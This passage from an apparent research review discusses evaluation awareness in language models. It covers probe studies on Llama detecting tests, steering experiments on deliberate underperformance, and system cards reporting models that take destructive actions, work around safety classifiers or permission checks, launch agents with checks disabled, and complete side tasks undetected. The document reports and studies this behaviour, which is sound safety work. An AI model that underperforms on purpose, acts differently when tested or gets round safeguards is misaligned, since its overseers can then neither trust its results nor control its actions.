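Another weakness of tests with known answers is that a model may recognise them as tests and behave accordingly. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) probed Llama 3.3 70B for this recognition, using the difference in mean activations between testing and deployment contexts. Their six probes had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.83 on a benchmark of prompts from the two contexts. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the layer for each probe was chosen from 80 by its score on the same benchmark. The probe they selected for further work scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and about 0.6 for classifiers based on prompt length or special characters.

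They then applied the probe to existing tests for deception. It classified every prompt from a test about insider trading as test-like, along with 94% of prompts from a test for deliberate underperformance, 81% from a role-playing test and 37% from a set of shorter, more realistic scenarios. Results from the first three may therefore be weaker evidence of how a model behaves in real use. It is less clear that Llama "thinks" it is being tested. The probe may be recognising a style of text, since test-like prompts tended to be longer and more structured, and it also flagged real users' mathematics questions that looked like benchmark items.

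Two later studies are consistent with this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes can separate test prompts from real ones in base models, although further training on example conversations makes the separation clearer. A base model's training data includes many benchmarks and chats, so the model could distinguish them without representing its own situation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) fitted such probes to 35 open models and found that the signal was typically strongest just before the middle layer. Steering along the probe direction at a single layer barely changed the behaviour of the three models tested, so the paper's main experiments steer several layers at once.

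Nguyen and colleagues also had trouble using their probes to change behaviour. Llama answered 58.6% of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, but only 15.6% when the prompt led it to underperform. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the difference, while adding a sentence suggesting that the model was in deployment recovered 83%. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%. A feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost as much as the best one, so some of that recovery may come from disrupting the model enough that it stops following the instruction.

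Even a probe that reliably detected test awareness would have found a belief about the situation, not an aim.

### What developers report

Developers now include internal measurements of this kind in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring the model's unspoken awareness of being tested, suppressing the internal representation of that awareness, and looking for unspoken awareness of graders in training transcripts.

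The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 comes a little closer to addressing motives. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. In Haralambiev's terms, this counts against the explanation that the model sees nothing wrong with what it is doing. But this awareness is a belief, whereas the claim that the model acts for the user's sake is about its aim, so that claim needs separate evidence.

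Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic judges that these actions aimed at finishing the user's task and not at "any independent goal". It supports this judgement with its monitoring of how staff used the model, not with a probe. It presents its analyses of the model's internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment, as a check on whether the behavioural evidence can be trusted.

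That check matters more now because, according to the same card, Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, measures a related tendency by counting cases in which the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. This count misses any awareness the model doesn't write down, which Anthropic's internal measurements are meant to detect. OpenAI cautions in the card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.
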